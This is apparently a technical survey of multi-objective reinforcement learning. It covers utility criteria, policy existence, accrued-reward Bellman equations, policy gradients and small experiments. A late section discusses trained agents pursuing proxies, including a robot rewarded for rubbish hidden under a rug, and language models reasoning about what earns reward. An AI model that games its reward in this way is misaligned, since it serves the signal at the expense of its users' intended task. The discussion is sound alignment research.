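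Under SER, if any policy is best, some memoryless policy is equally good, because for every policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same expected return from the start. The memoryless policy may have to choose at random. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can collect one unit of either reward and whose user wants to maximise the lower of the two expected totals. Suppose the agent makes this choice at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always collecting the same reward leaves the other at 0. Alternating gives totals of 5.26 and 4.74, so the minimum is 4.74. A fair coin flip at every step gives an expected total of 5 for each, which is the best possible minimum. Skalse and Abate suggest that such a user may need a policy that changes over time, but in this example the same coin flip at every step is enough.

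For ESR, Rodriguez-Soto proves a similar result only by assuming that if some policy can produce a given return, some memoryless policy can too. He conjectures that this is always true but doesn't prove it. He concludes that some memoryless policy is at least as good as every policy with memory, which is too strong even with the assumption.

An example in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) contradicts this. The utility is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of what the users receive. For two users it is $\sqrt{xy}$, which is continuous and equals 0 if either user gets nothing. In the two-user version, one user is chosen at random to receive one unit. The agent then reaches the same state whichever user was chosen, and gives one unit to a user of its choice. If it remembers who received the first unit, it can give the second to the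 other user and always achieve a utility of 1. Without memory it can only guess, so its average utility is 0.5. With $n$ users, the average utility is 1 with memory and $1/n$ without. Rodriguez-Soto's assumption holds in this task, because an agent that guesses at random can produce every possible return.

His proof is mistaken because it compares memoryless policies only with each other. If the agent may use memory, a continuous utility does have a best policy under ESR, and the assumption seems unnecessary. Discounting makes late rewards so small that they barely change a continuous utility. An endless episode is therefore close to one of fixed length, for which a best policy always exists, and a standard limiting argument extends this result to endless episodes.

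### Plans that look worse part-way through

So far, "best" has meant best from one starting state. A stricter requirement is that a single policy be best from every state. With a single reward, this is no harder to satisfy, because the rest of a best plan is itself a best plan. Standard algorithms rely on this fact, known as Bellman's principle, when they score an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the next state.

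Theorem 10 shows how the principle can fail under ESR, with the utility $x^2 + y^2$. In the first state the agent has only one action, which gives the reward (1,0) and leads to a second state. There the agent chooses between the rewards (0,6) and (4,4), and the episode ends.

| Where the evaluation starts | Utility if the agent chooses (0,6) | Utility if the agent chooses (4,4) |
|---|---|---|
| First state | $1^2 + 6^2 = 37$ | $5^2 + 4^2 = 41$ |
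| Second state | $0^2 + 6^2 = 36$ | $4^2 + 4^2 = 32$ |

The best plan from the first state is to choose (4,4), but from the second state (0,6) looks better. Rodriguez-Soto calls such plans contradictory policies and concludes that no policy is best from both states. He warns that most current algorithms evaluate policies only from the start of the episode. They would score a policy that is best throughout the same as one that is best only from the start, and the designer would not find out that her utility function creates a conflict.

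However, the conflict arises only because the second row leaves out the reward the agent has already collected. An agent that arrives in the second state with (1,0) chooses between totals of (1,6) and (5,4), and (5,4) is still better. An agent whose episode begins there has collected nothing and should choose (0,6). A policy that accounts for accrued reward can do both, so it scores 41 from the first state and 36 from the second, the best possible in each case. The proof of Theorem 10 covers only policies that ignore accrued reward.

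The Chebyshev utility, a common choice in multi-objective work, shows the mistake more clearly. It penalises an outcome by its largest weighted distance from a target. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, the target is (3.5, 20) and the second objective has a weight of 1/19. The agent first receives (1,0), then chooses between (2,20) and (3,1). From the start, the totals are (3,20), with a penalty of 0.5, and (4,1), with a penalty of 1, so (2,20) is the better choice. If the agent ignores the reward it has already received, the penalties from the second state are 1.5 and 1, and (3,1) wrongly looks better. The agent has already collected 1 of the 3.5 it needs on the first objective, so the target for the remaining reward should be (2.5, 20), which makes (2,20) the better choice again.

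The same thing can happen with a single reward. In Theorem 11, the agent first receives 10, then chooses between a certain 19 and a coin flip between 30 and 10. The user's utility equals the total up to 10, rises steeply to 200 at a total of 20, and is ten times the total after that. Counting the first 10, the coin flip gives a total of 40 or 20, for an average utility of 300, and the certain 19 gives a total of 29, for a utility of 290. If the agent ignores the first 10 when it chooses, the coin flip averages only 155 and the certain 19 is worth 181. Here too, an agent that counts what it has already received will keep to its original plan and take the coin flip.

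Some utilities avoid the conflict even if the agent ignores accrued reward. Under SER, Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 6 covers every strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, such as the exponential of $2x - y$. One policy with a fixed action in each state is then best from every state, because an increasing function doesn't change which weighted sum is highest. A policy that is best from the start remains best in every state it can reach. Under ESR, he proves this only for affine functions, which are weighted sums plus a constant. The utility in Theorem 11 is an increasing function of a single reward, so it would avoid the conflict under SER. Under ESR, which risks are worth taking depends on the accrued reward, because the function's slope is uneven.

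Accounting for accrued reward doesn't settle every conflict under SER. Suppose the utility is the minimum of the two objectives, and a coin flip decides whether the agent will choose between (10,0) and (4,4) or between (0,10) and (4,4). Always taking the extreme option gives an expected return of (5,5) and a utility of 5, while always taking (4,4) gives a utility of 4. After the coin lands, however, the extreme option has a utility of 0 because it gives nothing on one objective. The accrued reward is still (0,0), so it can't explain the difference. The original plan remains right for a user with an SER utility, but an agent that replans after each coin flip will choose (4,4), giving her a utility of 4 instead of 5.

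### Strict priorities

The theorems so far start from a utility function, but some preferences don't have one. A user with a lexicographic preference considers the second objective only to break ties on the first. She might, for example, refuse to give up any safety for better performance. When policies can randomise, no utility function can express her ranking, including a weighted sum. Rodriguez-Soto credits this result to the economist Gérard Debreu.

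A counting argument shows why. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, three actions give the rewards (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The agent can achieve any expected first reward $p$ between 0 and 1 by choosing among them at random. For each $p$, the expected second reward can be anything from $1-p$ to 1.

For every $p$ above 0, a utility function would have to give $(p, 1)$ a higher number than $(p, 1-p)$, so each $p$ would have its own interval between those two numbers. The intervals could not overlap, because every policy with a higher $p$ must rank above every policy with a lower one. Each interval would contain at least one fraction of whole numbers, different from those in the others. There are too few fractions for this, because a list can include every fraction but not every number between 0 and 1. The utility function therefore can't exist. The argument applies to any way of giving each policy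 a single number, so it rules out ESR as well as SER.

The user in this example still has a best policy, which is always to take (1,1). The utility $10x + y$ also selects this policy, although it ranks some others wrongly. More generally, Rodriguez-Soto proves in Theorem 12 that if a preference is complete and transitive and has a best policy in every state, then some utility function selects the same best policies.

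The theorem is of little practical use, because the utility function in its proof gives positive numbers to the best outcomes and 0 to all others. The user must already know the best outcomes to write down that function, and a learning method gets no indication of which poor policies are closer to them. The ESR half of the theorem also has a counterexample. A user may prefer a fair coin flip between (1,0) and (0,1) to either outcome for certain. No utility function can represent this preference under ESR, because the value of the coin flip is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which can't be higher than both.

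Simple substitutes such as $10x + y$ can fail when the options change. If a fourth action gives (0.95, 2), its utility is 11.5, while that of (1, 1) is 11, so the agent would sacrifice some of the first objective, which the user said it must never do. She could instead state how much sacrifice is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues describe planning methods with "slack", which allow some loss on the main objective in return for gains on the others. Slack changes the preference, but perhaps in a way many users would accept, since a strictly lexicographic user would give up any amount of performance for the smallest measurable gain in safety.

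### Best policies that are hard to find

Even when a best policy exists, computing it may take too long. Fan and colleagues prove this for Nash welfare under ESR. In their proof, items arrive one at a time and the agent gives each to one of several users, whose reward is the item's value to them. Nothing is random, so the best policy is the division of the items with the highest Nash welfare.

Earlier work had shown that finding this division is NP-hard, even if it only has to come within a certain constant factor of the best. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. If they are right, no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best policy in all tasks of this kind. More data would not help, because the agent already knows the value of every item.

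Maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns (SER) is much easier. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2021) describe a method for concave utilities of long-run average rewards. SER is easier partly because a lottery for an indivisible item counts as dividing it, just as policy B's coin flip in the village example shared the water equally on average. Fan and colleagues choose the harder criterion because they don't want to count such lotteries as fair.

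The hardness result concerns worst cases, and its proof allows any number of users. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) gives an algorithm for ESR that finds a nearly best policy in pseudopolynomial time when the number of objectives is fixed and the utility function is smooth. Pseudopolynomial time is polynomial in the values of the numbers involved, but not in how many digits they have.

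The algorithm uses a version of Bellman's principle that includes accrued reward and time. Let $V_k(s, \mathbf{z})$ be the best expected utility when the agent is in state $s$, has collected $\mathbf{z}$ and has $k$ steps left. Without discounting,

$$V_k(s, \mathbf{z}) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}\big(s', \mathbf{z} + \mathbf{r}(s,a)\big), \qquad V_0(s, \mathbf{z}) = u(\mathbf{z}),$$

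where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The utility function applies only at the end, to the whole total, and the agent works backwards from there. The number of possible totals grows quickly with each extra objective, so it matters that the number of objectives is fixed. Peng and colleagues require a smooth utility because otherwise a tiny change in accrued reward could change the utility by a large amount, as it does at the jump in Theorem 9.

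They illustrate the need for memory with a taxi that has three time steps left. It starts in neighbourhood A and can complete three rides there, drive to neighbourhood B and complete two, or complete one in each. The possible totals are (3,0), (0,2) and (1,1). The total (1,1) has the highest Nash welfare, but no weighted sum selects it. To achieve it, the taxi must serve a passenger in A at the first step and leave A at the second, so it has to act differently in the same place. Without memory or a clock, the best it can do is flip a fair coin whenever it is in A, which achieves (1,1) only a quarter of the time. A clock would be enough for the taxi, but in the example with two users the agent has to know who has already received a unit.

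Whether a best policy needs memory or randomness therefore depends on where the utility function is applied. Under RSR, it needs neither. Under ESR, it may need to remember the elapsed time and accrued reward, but it never needs randomness, because adding the time and accrued reward to the state turns the task into one with a single reward. Under SER, it may need randomness but not memory. Mertens and colleagues accordingly say that a designer who wants to cover all three criteria generally needs policies with both. Many standard algorithms train a policy that depends only on the current state. If that state omits the accrued reward, these algorithms may be unable to learn the best policy for an ESR utility.

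## Analysis of what learning algorithms optimise

Even when a utility function has a best policy, a learning algorithm may move towards a different one. The algorithm's update rule determines which quantity it increases, and a little algebra is usually enough to identify that quantity. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, estimate how much reward will follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if good outcomes followed them.

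### Scoring only the future

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which leaves out past rewards. This is harmless with a linear utility, because past rewards add the same amount to the utility of every option.

Ignoring accrued reward can lead to a worse choice when the utility function is the minimum. Suppose that on day one of the village example the agent sent 6 units to the first village, so the accrued reward is (6,0). On day two it can send 6 more units to either village. A learner that scores only future reward scores both choices 0, since min(6,0) = min(0,6) = 0. But the utility of the whole episode is min(12,0) = 0 if the first village gets the water again, and min(6,6) = 6 if the second village gets it.

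Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, state the general problem. If $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the accrued reward before step $t$, then for a non-linear $u$

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\mathbf{z}_t + \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^i \mathbf{r}_i\Big)\Big] \neq u(\mathbf{z}_t) + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^i \mathbf{r}_i\Big)\Big].$$

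In the village example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 0. Their illustration is an investment banker who has a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depends on returns. After a loss, only an increasingly risky strategy can still earn the bonus, so the banker's best choice depends on the results so far.

The learner can also be wrong without a tie. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with utility $\log x + \log y$, which ranks outcomes by the product $xy$, and options (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9). An agent that has collected nothing should choose (4,4), whose product is 16. If it has already collected (2,0), the totals are (11,1), (6,4) and (3,9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so it should choose (1,9). A learner that ignores accrued reward chooses (4,4) in both cases, so its second choice is wrong.

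A simple fix is to store a vector of expected future rewards for each action, add the reward already collected, and apply $u$ to the sum. This works if nothing is random. Otherwise the method averages over future chance events before applying $u$, as SER does, but treats past chance events as fixed. Suppose the agent has collected nothing and can choose between (4,4) and a fair lottery over (12,0) and (0,12). The method scores the lottery at min(6,6) = 6 and takes it, although under ESR the lottery is worth 0. The method doesn't reliably maximise SER either, because it replans after each chance event. In the earlier example, the user with an SER utility lost a fifth of what she could have had because of such replanning.

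### What it costs to track accrued reward

The full repair for ESR, based on the theorems above, is to add accrued reward and time to the state and reward each increase in utility. This increases the number of states, and if rewards can take any value in a range, the agent may never see the same total twice. It must then generalise from similar totals, which is risky near a threshold, where similar totals have very different utilities.

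The new reward can also be hard to learn from. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a driver who crosses a country on a limited budget. The state records the city and the remaining budget, and the driver receives a non-zero reward only for reaching the destination within budget. This reward specifies the best policy correctly, but it may be poor for learning and exploration because no reward along the way distinguishes a good route from a bad one. Kim and colleagues reward each increase in utility partly to give earlier feedback. This may not help much when the utility function is the minimum, since in the village example the first day still earns 0 and the second earns all 6.

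A policy that takes accrued reward as an input also needs someone to keep measuring the rewards after deployment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes this requirement. Measuring rewards is easy for a taxi that counts its rides, but much harder if they came from human judges who are no longer available after training.

### The policy gradient for ESR

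Policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation. Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters, $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, and $\mathbf{R}(\tau)$ its return vector. The gradient of ESR is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})] = \sum_\tau u(\mathbf{R}(\tau))\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[u(\mathbf{R}(\tau)) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{z}_t, t)\Big].$$

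The first step holds because a trajectory's utility is a fixed number, so only its probability depends on $\theta$. The second uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum of terms for the environment and terms for the policy, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own episodes without knowing how the environment works. The formula does not contain the derivative of $u$, so it holds even when $u$ is a threshold function.

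Expected Utility Policy Gradient, an algorithm that Hayes, Reymond and colleagues use as a benchmark, implements this formula. If a designer omits $\mathbf{z}_t$ and $t$ from the policy's inputs, the formula still gives the exact gradient of ESR, but the search covers only policies without memory. These can be much worse than policies with memory, as in the two-user task of Fan and colleagues.

A common shortcut in policy-gradient code can cause a worse error. The code multiplies each action's term by only the rewards that came after it, because the action can't have affected earlier ones. Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, note that for a weighted sum of returns, dropping past rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged. But applying a non-linear $u$ to the later rewards alone causes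 the same error as Q-learning in the village example. Multiplying by $u(\mathbf{R}) - u(\mathbf{z}_t)$ instead is safe, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the action and so doesn't change the average gradient.

Even a gradient that is right on average can be too noisy to use. In *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function*, Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) report that existing policy-based methods, including Expected Utility Policy Gradient, have high variance, learn inefficiently and often settle on inferior policies. They were presenting a competing algorithm, so they had a reason to stress these weaknesses. But Expected Utility Policy Gradient does judge every action in an episode by the utility of the whole episode, which makes it hard to tell which actions helped.

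### The policy gradient for SER

Under SER, the utility function applies to the vector of expected returns $\mathbf{J} = (J_1, \dots, J_d)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, u(\mathbf{J}) = \sum_m \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_m} \nabla_\theta J_m = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_m w_m R_m(\tau)\Big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad w_m = \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_m}(\mathbf{J}).$$

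This is the ordinary policy gradient for a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the slopes of $u$ at the current expected return. The weights change as the policy improves on one objective, so the value of an action in one state depends on how the policy performs in other states.

The agent has to estimate $\mathbf{J}$ from sampled episodes. Even if the estimate is right on average, the weights computed from it usually aren't. For example, the weights for $u = \log x + \log y$ are $1/J_x$ and $1/J_y$. Suppose the first objective's return is 1 or 9 with equal probability and the second's is always 5. Both average 5, so both weights should be 0.2. If the agent estimates the first weight from a single episode, it gets 1 or 1/9, which averages 0.56. With two episodes the average is 0.38, and with 100 it is 0.201. A learner with small samples therefore overweights the first objective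 on average, only because its return varies more.

Bai and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ episodes. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best utility, their method needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) reduces this to roughly $1/\epsilon^2$, the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. If the slopes of $u$ change smoothly, most of the bias cancels and a standard method achieves this rate. The logarithm meets this condition as long as every expected return stays above some positive minimum.

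For less smooth utilities, Ganesh and Aggarwal correct the bias by occasionally taking a large sample. The agent first computes the weights from one episode. It then draws a level $q$ with probability $1/2^q$ and collects $2^q$ episodes. It computes the weights from all of these episodes and from the first half, and adds $2^q$ times the difference to the one-episode weights. The multiplier offsets the rarity of the larger samples, so the result is on average the same as always using the largest sample. If the largest sample is 1,024 episodes, the agent needs about ten episodes on average.

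Neither paper's guarantees cover the minimum, because its weights jump from (1,0) to (0,1) where the two expected returns are equal, which is often where the best policy lies. A designer might avoid slopes by applying the minimum to each batch's average return and using the result as the score. With one episode per batch, this is ESR. In the earlier three-action example, a coin flip between (10,0) and (0,10) is worth 5 under SER, more than the 4 from (4,4). In batches of two, however, the coin flip scores only 2.5 on average, and it doesn't score higher than (4,4) until each batch has 16 episodes. The batch size, which most engineers regard as a computational matter, would then determine which policy scores higher.

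### Rewards that change during training

Concave utilities are the easiest non-linear utilities to maximise under SER. Expected returns, as in the proof by Skalse and Abate, are linear in a policy's expected visit counts. The achievable visit counts form a convex set, since an agent can flip a coin between any two policies at the start of an episode and get the average of their counts. Every local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is a global maximum, so a policy is optimal if no small change to its visit counts raises the utility.

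An agent can reach this maximum with an ordinary algorithm if its reward changes during learning. Take the options (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9) again, with utility $\log x + \log y$ and nothing collected so far. If the agent starts by always choosing (9,1), the derivatives of the utility at that return give weights of 1/9 and 1. The three options then score 2, 4.4 and 9.1, so the algorithm picks (1,9). Mixing the two policies equally gives an expected return of (5,5) and weights of 0.2 each. The options now score 2, 1.6 and 2. None of them beats the mixture's own score of 2, so the mixture is the best policy under SER.

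The agent has to keep the mixture. If it replaced the old policy with the new one, the weights would flip and it would alternate between (9,1) and (1,9) forever. Training on the final weights of 0.2 doesn't work either, because the two extreme options tie and the algorithm may always choose the same one. A designer who saves only the latest policy when training ends could therefore lose the mixture. If there are few enough states, she can convert the mixture into a single policy that takes each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes it in that state.

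Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) address the same problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where each of several rewards must reach a threshold. They give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. To solve this, they add the weights to the state and keep adjusting them while the agent acts, so its behaviour alternates as needed. They prove that the agent's actions then come from the best policy.

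The absence of false peaks applies to the utility as a function of visit counts, but a neural network's parameters affect those counts in complicated ways. Bai and colleagues point out that the utility is generally not concave in the parameters, even when $u$ is concave. They add that some earlier guarantees rely on an assumption that holds when the policy has a separate probability for each action in each state, but may fail for other policies. The reliable cases are therefore concave SER utilities in problems small enough to store these probabilities in a table, and guarantees for large networks need further assumptions.

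A convex utility can create local optima even in a tiny problem. Suppose $u = x^2 + y^2$ and the agent chooses between (10,0), worth 100, and (0,9), worth 81. If it starts by choosing (10,0) 40 per cent of the time, small improvements lead it to (0,9), where it stays. Under ESR the utility's shape matters less, because adding accrued reward to the state turns any utility into an ordinary reward.

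### Learning from fixed data

In offline learning, the agent learns from recorded episodes and can't try anything new. Kim and colleagues cover ESR and SER together by writing the user's objective as

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})]\big),$$

where $F$ turns each episode's return into one or more utilities and $G$ combines their averages. If $F$ leaves the returns unchanged, this is SER, and if $G$ is a plain sum, it is ESR. Their method, AETDICE, handles $F$ by adding accrued reward and time to the state. It handles a concave $G$ by estimating how often the best policy would visit each situation compared with the recorded data, with a penalty for moving too far from the data. The agent then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those the best policy would take more often. The method treats the vector of averages as a separate variable, so it never applies $G$ to a small sample's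 average, and this removes the source of the SER bias.

The theory requires the data to contain every action in every reachable combination of state, accrued reward and time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more demanding than covering states and actions alone. In their taxi task, each recorded episode alternated between several policies, which produced many different totals of accrued reward. Logs from a product that has always run one policy might contain far fewer.

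The taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers. Over 100 episodes, the policy trained for ESR served both groups every time, while the SER policy served one group in some episodes and the other in the rest. Halfway through an episode in which the taxi had already served the first group three times, the ESR policy switched to the second group, while the SER policy continued serving the first. The theory predicts these behaviours.

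The numerical results are less convincing. In a task where a simulated ant can walk in two perpendicular directions, Kim and colleagues used an exponential utility that favours specialising in one. An ordinary method with all its weight on the second direction scored 1,221. AETDICE set up for ESR scored less, at 1,067, and a standard offline algorithm trained on the increases in utility scored only slightly more, at 1,251. Putting all the weight on one direction was always likely to do well under this utility, so the task isn't a good test of whether users need non-linear methods.

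Another of their experiments shows the danger of optimising a badly stated utility well. They rewarded a simulated walker for the distance it covered relative to the energy it used. When the utility mostly emphasised energy, the walker often collapsed. Adding a second utility that penalised low safety scores prevented this.

AETDICE also partly provides the combination of timescales that Mertens and colleagues found missing from existing methods. They note that a method that adds up rewards can include a per-step utility as an extra reward, and this would work for AETDICE too. But the theory behind AETDICE doesn't cover the long-run utility in their toxic-exposure example, because that utility is S-shaped and therefore not concave.

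### Changes that users may not notice

Some engineering steps change the objective even if the user never asked for anything non-linear. Early agents for Atari video games clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, which keeps the updates to a manageable size. Clipping is a non-linear utility applied at every step, in other words RSR. An agent that can collect either three items worth 1 point each or one item worth 100 sees clipped totals of 3 and 1, so it goes for the three small items. Dividing every reward by the same constant would also keep the numbers small, but without changing which policy is best. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards within a group of answers can change the objective too.)

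Discounting is easy to get wrong in policy-gradient code. If the user wants the highest discounted return from the start of the episode, a reward at step $h$ must be multiplied by $\gamma^h$, as it is in the formulas of Ganesh and Aggarwal. Code often restarts the discount at each action instead, so the update for an action at step $t$ multiplies a reward at step $h$ by $\gamma^{h-t}$. If the policy can learn each state separately, the best policy stays the same, because the change only rescales the updates in each state.

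If the policy has to behave alike in different states, restarting the discount at each step can reverse which action the agent learns. Suppose an agent can't tell the first step from the one ten steps later, and pressing a button gains 1 at the first step but loses 2 at the later one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later loss counts for only about 0.7 from the start, so the agent should press. Code that restarts the discount weighs the full loss of 2 against the gain of 1, and trains the agent not to press. The code therefore doesn't optimise this user's utility, even though that utility is linear. A user who never wanted discounting might prefer the result, but the code doesn't maximise the undiscounted return either, because it still discounts the rewards that follow each action.

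Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide learning. A designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it is, with a score of 0 at the end of the episode, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over an episode all the terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best when the utility is linear, but Vamplew and colleagues warn that it may when the utility is non-linear.

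Suppose the utility is the minimum, two policies have returns of (5,5) and (8,4), and the starting state has a score of 3. The first policy is better because its minimum is 5 rather than 4. Shaping the first objective subtracts 3 from each policy's first return, giving (2,5) and (5,4), so the second policy now has the higher minimum, 4 rather than 2. Under RSR the shaping rewards needn't cancel, because $u$ applies to each step separately. Vamplew and colleagues suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective, so that the agent can still evaluate the true utility. For ESR, the designer can also add the shaping reward to the increases in utility, which are an ordinary reward in the enlarged state, so the usual guarantee applies again.

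### Policies that pursue something else

Even if none of these errors occurs and every update increases exactly what the user stated, the trained policy may still pursue something else. *Utility ≠ Reward* distinguishes a system that has been optimised for a goal from one that itself optimises for that goal. Evolution selected humans for replication, but most people don't pursue replication itself, and a bottle cap can be highly optimised for its purpose without pursuing anything. The essay is adapted from a 2019 talk about joint work with Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse.

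The essay argues that in reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to change the policy between actions, but the policy usually doesn't receive the reward when it chooses an action. At best, the policy has learned some internal stand-in for the reward, and many stand-ins can fit the same training. In the essay's example, an agent learns to reach the exits of mazes in which every exit door is red. In new mazes, the doors are blue and other objects are red. The agent might still find the exit or might break down, but it might also go skilfully to a red object every time.

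The maze is a thought experiment, but the shield-collecting agent of Shah and colleagues is real. It kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, although its reward was correct throughout. An agent trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did much better. Both agents had the same reward, so the first agent's behaviour was probably due to its training experience. We can't tell from the experiment whether the agent represented shields as a goal or had acquired a habit.

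Some alignment researchers go further and doubt that training will usually produce agents that seek reward for its own sake. They think reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to it. If someone rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training mostly strengthens its tendencies to recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot might later work out that pressing the button itself would produce reward, but nothing in its training has made it act on this.

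Training selects for high reward, which is a stronger reason to expect agents that seek reward when doing so earns more than doing the intended task. If a robot earns reward only by putting rubbish away, training favours a robot that aims to tidy just as strongly as one that aims for reward. If a faulty camera also gives reward for rubbish hidden under a rug, the robot that aims for reward earns more. There are also theorems that Q-learning converges to a policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is impossible for a robot that could destroy itself.

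The argument is also weaker for some kinds of agent. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward pursues predicted reward because its designer built it to. Language models learn about rewards and training from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already reason about what will earn reward, and training could strengthen that reasoning. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens. The argument is weaker too for agents that track accrued reward, because the policy receives its past rewards as an input. This removes one of the essay's arguments that a policy can't pursue reward, although it doesn't make the policy do so.

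This failure doesn't depend on the form of the utility function, unlike those of the Bellman equation and the SER gradient. It can happen with a linear utility or a single reward, even if the algorithm computes every gradient exactly and the policy scores perfectly in training. Correcting the formula won't help, but training in situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour might. Non-linear utilities make such training harder to arrange, because the reward accrued so far becomes part of the situation. An agent trained on 50-step episodes and then run for 200 steps will reach reward totals it has never seen, even if every place it visits is familiar.

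## Experiments in small simulated tasks

Analysing an algorithm can show which errors it might make, but not how often it makes them or how much they reduce the user's utility. Experiments can measure both if the task is small enough to work out the best policy and compare it with the one the algorithm learned.

### Space Traders

In Space Traders, a ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. The agent chooses one of three routes at each planet, and a failed trip ends the episode. Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley used the task in 2022 to study value-based learning when outcomes are random. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested several fixes in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024).

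| Planet | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – |
| A | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 |
| A | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| B | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – |
| B | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 |
| B | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The first objective gives the agent a reward of 1 if the ship gets back to A and 0 otherwise. The second gives a penalty equal to the time each trip takes. The user wants the fastest policy that completes at least 88 per cent of missions. Completion rate and time are both averaged over many missions, so the criterion is SER.

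If the agent always takes the same route from each planet, it has nine possible policies. Three of them reach 88 per cent.

| Route from A | Route from B | Missions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |

The best policy is therefore to go out directly and come back indirectly. Ding and colleagues' baseline, a form of Q-learning that adds expected accrued reward to the state, tends to learn to go out indirectly and come back directly. At B, the accrued success is 0 however the ship got there. The direct route back succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which clears the threshold, and the agent chooses it because it is faster. Going out directly as well would complete only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of missions, which is below the threshold, so the agent has to go out indirectly.

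The agent makes the wrong choice at B. Missions that failed on the way out count towards the SER average, so an agent that went out directly needs to avoid more failures on the way back. But those missions never reached B, so the values the agent learns there leave them out. Tracking accrued reward doesn't help, because it describes only the current episode and the missing information is about other episodes.

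In 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes each, the baseline ended with the best policy in one run. Thirteen runs ended with the reverse policy, which takes 37 per cent longer, and four ended with a policy of two indirect trips. The other two ended with a policy that completes only 85 per cent of missions.

By the same reasoning, and ignoring noise, this kind of learner finds the best of the nine policies if the threshold is above 90 per cent or no higher than 76.5 per cent. At thresholds in between, it settles on a slower policy.

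The nine policies are also all deterministic, and a policy that makes random choices can do better under SER. Suppose the agent teleports from A 80 per cent of the time, goes out indirectly the other 20 per cent, and always comes back indirectly. It completes exactly 88 per cent of missions in an average time of 11.2, compared with 14.5 for the best of the nine. Ding and colleagues looked only for deterministic policies, which some applications require.

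### Repairing the learner

One repair gives a failed mission a reward of −1 on the success objective and sets the threshold to 0.76 to match. An agent that goes out directly reaches B with an expected accrued reward of −0.1. The direct route back is worth 0.8 on average, which would bring the total to 0.7, below the threshold. The agent therefore correctly takes the indirect route back. With this change, the agent found the best policy in 10 of the 20 runs.

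The repair works only if the penalty arrives at the right time. When Ding and colleagues added a state between the choice of the direct route from A and that route's possible failure, the expected accrued reward at B returned to 0, and none of the 20 runs found the best policy.

Another repair, called MOSS, gives the agent information about other episodes. For each state, it records how often episodes reach it and what the other episodes earn on average. It then scores each action by its estimated effect on the average over all episodes. MOSS found the best policy in 15 runs. Ding and colleagues then swapped the time penalties of the two planets, which made it best to go out indirectly and come back directly. The learned policies didn't change, so 15 runs ended with the old best policy and none found the new one.

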